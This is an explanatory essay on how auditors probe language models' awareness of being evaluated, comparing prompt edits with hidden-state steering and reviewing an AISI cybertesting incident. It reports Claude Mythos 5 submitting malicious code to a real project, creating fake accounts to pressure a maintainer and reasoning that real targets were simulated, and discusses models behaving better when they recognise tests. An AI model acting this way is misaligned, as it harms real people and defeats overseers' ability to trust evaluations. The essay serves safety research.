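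An auditor also cannot rely on what the model says about being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. When AISI asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 brought up being tested without being asked in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

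### The same model tested at both levels

Donnelly and colleagues made a direct comparison possible by training a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognized a test, but not to discuss this in its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers with the sign when they added a statement to the prompt and when they shifted the hidden states toward "evaluation" or "deployment". MMLU consists of exam questions, HarmBench of harmful requests, and WildChat of conversations with real users.

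| Change | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 5.0 | 14.8 |
| Prompt: this is an evaluation | 99.9 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Prompt: this is not an evaluation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Prompt: this is deployment | 98.3 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Hidden states toward evaluation | 99.9 | 40.8 | 37.5 |
| Hidden states toward deployment | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

On exam questions, editing the text and editing the hidden states seem to give different results. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation made the sign disappear, but shifting the hidden states toward deployment left it in 91% of answers. An auditor who had tried only the second intervention might have concluded that the sign had little to do with recognizing a test.

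However, the two statements in the prompt disagree just as much. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a model can be deployed and evaluated at the same time, so telling it that it is deployed doesn't contradict the evidence from a multiple-choice question that it is being evaluated. The shift in hidden states also contrasted evaluation with deployment, so it may have moved the model along a similar, less relevant distinction. The wording of a text edit and the examples used to find an internal direction both determine which concept the auditor tests.

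The statement "this is not an evaluation" may also have worked partly as an instruction, because the researchers had trained the model on documents describing the rule for using the sign. The sign is harmless, so these results measure whether the model treats a prompt as a test but don't show that it behaves better during one.

Shifting the hidden states worked better than reading them. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds of method for predicting from the hidden states whether the sign would appear. The best had a median AUROC of 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where guessing gives 0.5. An auditor who suppresses a model's recognition of tests therefore cannot yet reliably confirm that the recognition is gone.

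Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in ordinary open models. In all six models, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real conversations, but the strength of this internal signal hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested (the correlation was below 0.19 at every layer). Adding the same signal to the hidden states made models mention being tested more, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. At full strength, the added vector was as large as an average hidden state, and strong settings made one model return empty answers. The experiment shows that the signal can produce such statements, but doesn't show that it normally does.

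### Telling a model that its target is real

The clearest recent text edits come from AISI's investigation of an incident in its own testing, summarized in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs, all with the company's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

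Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated characters, so it may have attacked them because it took them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in a simulated replay, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model resumed its task from a summary of earlier work, to which they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. In separate runs, they asked the model about the maintainer instead of letting it continue.

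After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

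These edits rule out the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked information about its target. They don't show what it thought the maintainer was during the attack, because its answers came from separate runs. It may have disbelieved the summary once it resumed the task, or it may have attacked regardless of whether the target was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues favor an explanation they call motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested, and all of the clearly invalid ones supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. On this account, the model claims that the target is simulated partly because it is trying to finish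 the task. Suppressing the internal representation of "simulated" might then fail to stop the attack, just as the edits did. That experiment would help show whether the representation causes the behavior or only accompanies it.

### Why fewer attacks may not mean a safer model

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 varied scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. The rate was 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

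The newer Claude models also recognized the purpose of the scenarios much more often than Mythos 5, which considered in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). The researchers therefore say they cannot tell whether the newer models have become better behaved or only better at noticing this kind of test.

"This is a test" covers two beliefs that distort results in opposite directions. A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. A model that believes its targets are simulated may behave worse, because it thinks no one will be harmed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate in a real network could be different. An auditor who edits a prompt or suppresses a representation has to specify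 which belief she means to change.

A low rate can also depend on circumstances unrelated to either belief. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning for holding back was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas the newer Claude models' reasoning was mostly about harm or the limits of the exercise. GPT-5.5's rate could therefore rise in a setting where attacks are easier.

Suppressing the newer Claude models' recognition of alignment tests would give evidence that prompts alone cannot. If attacks became common, and equally large random changes to the hidden states did not make them common, recognizing the tests had probably kept the models from attacking. If attacks stayed rare, the models might be better aligned, or the suppression might have missed the models' encoding of recognition, as it seems to have missed the encoding of exam questions in Donnelly and colleagues' model.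 More realistic scenarios would help in either case, a lesson Anthropic also drew from its work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 described real targets as simulated.
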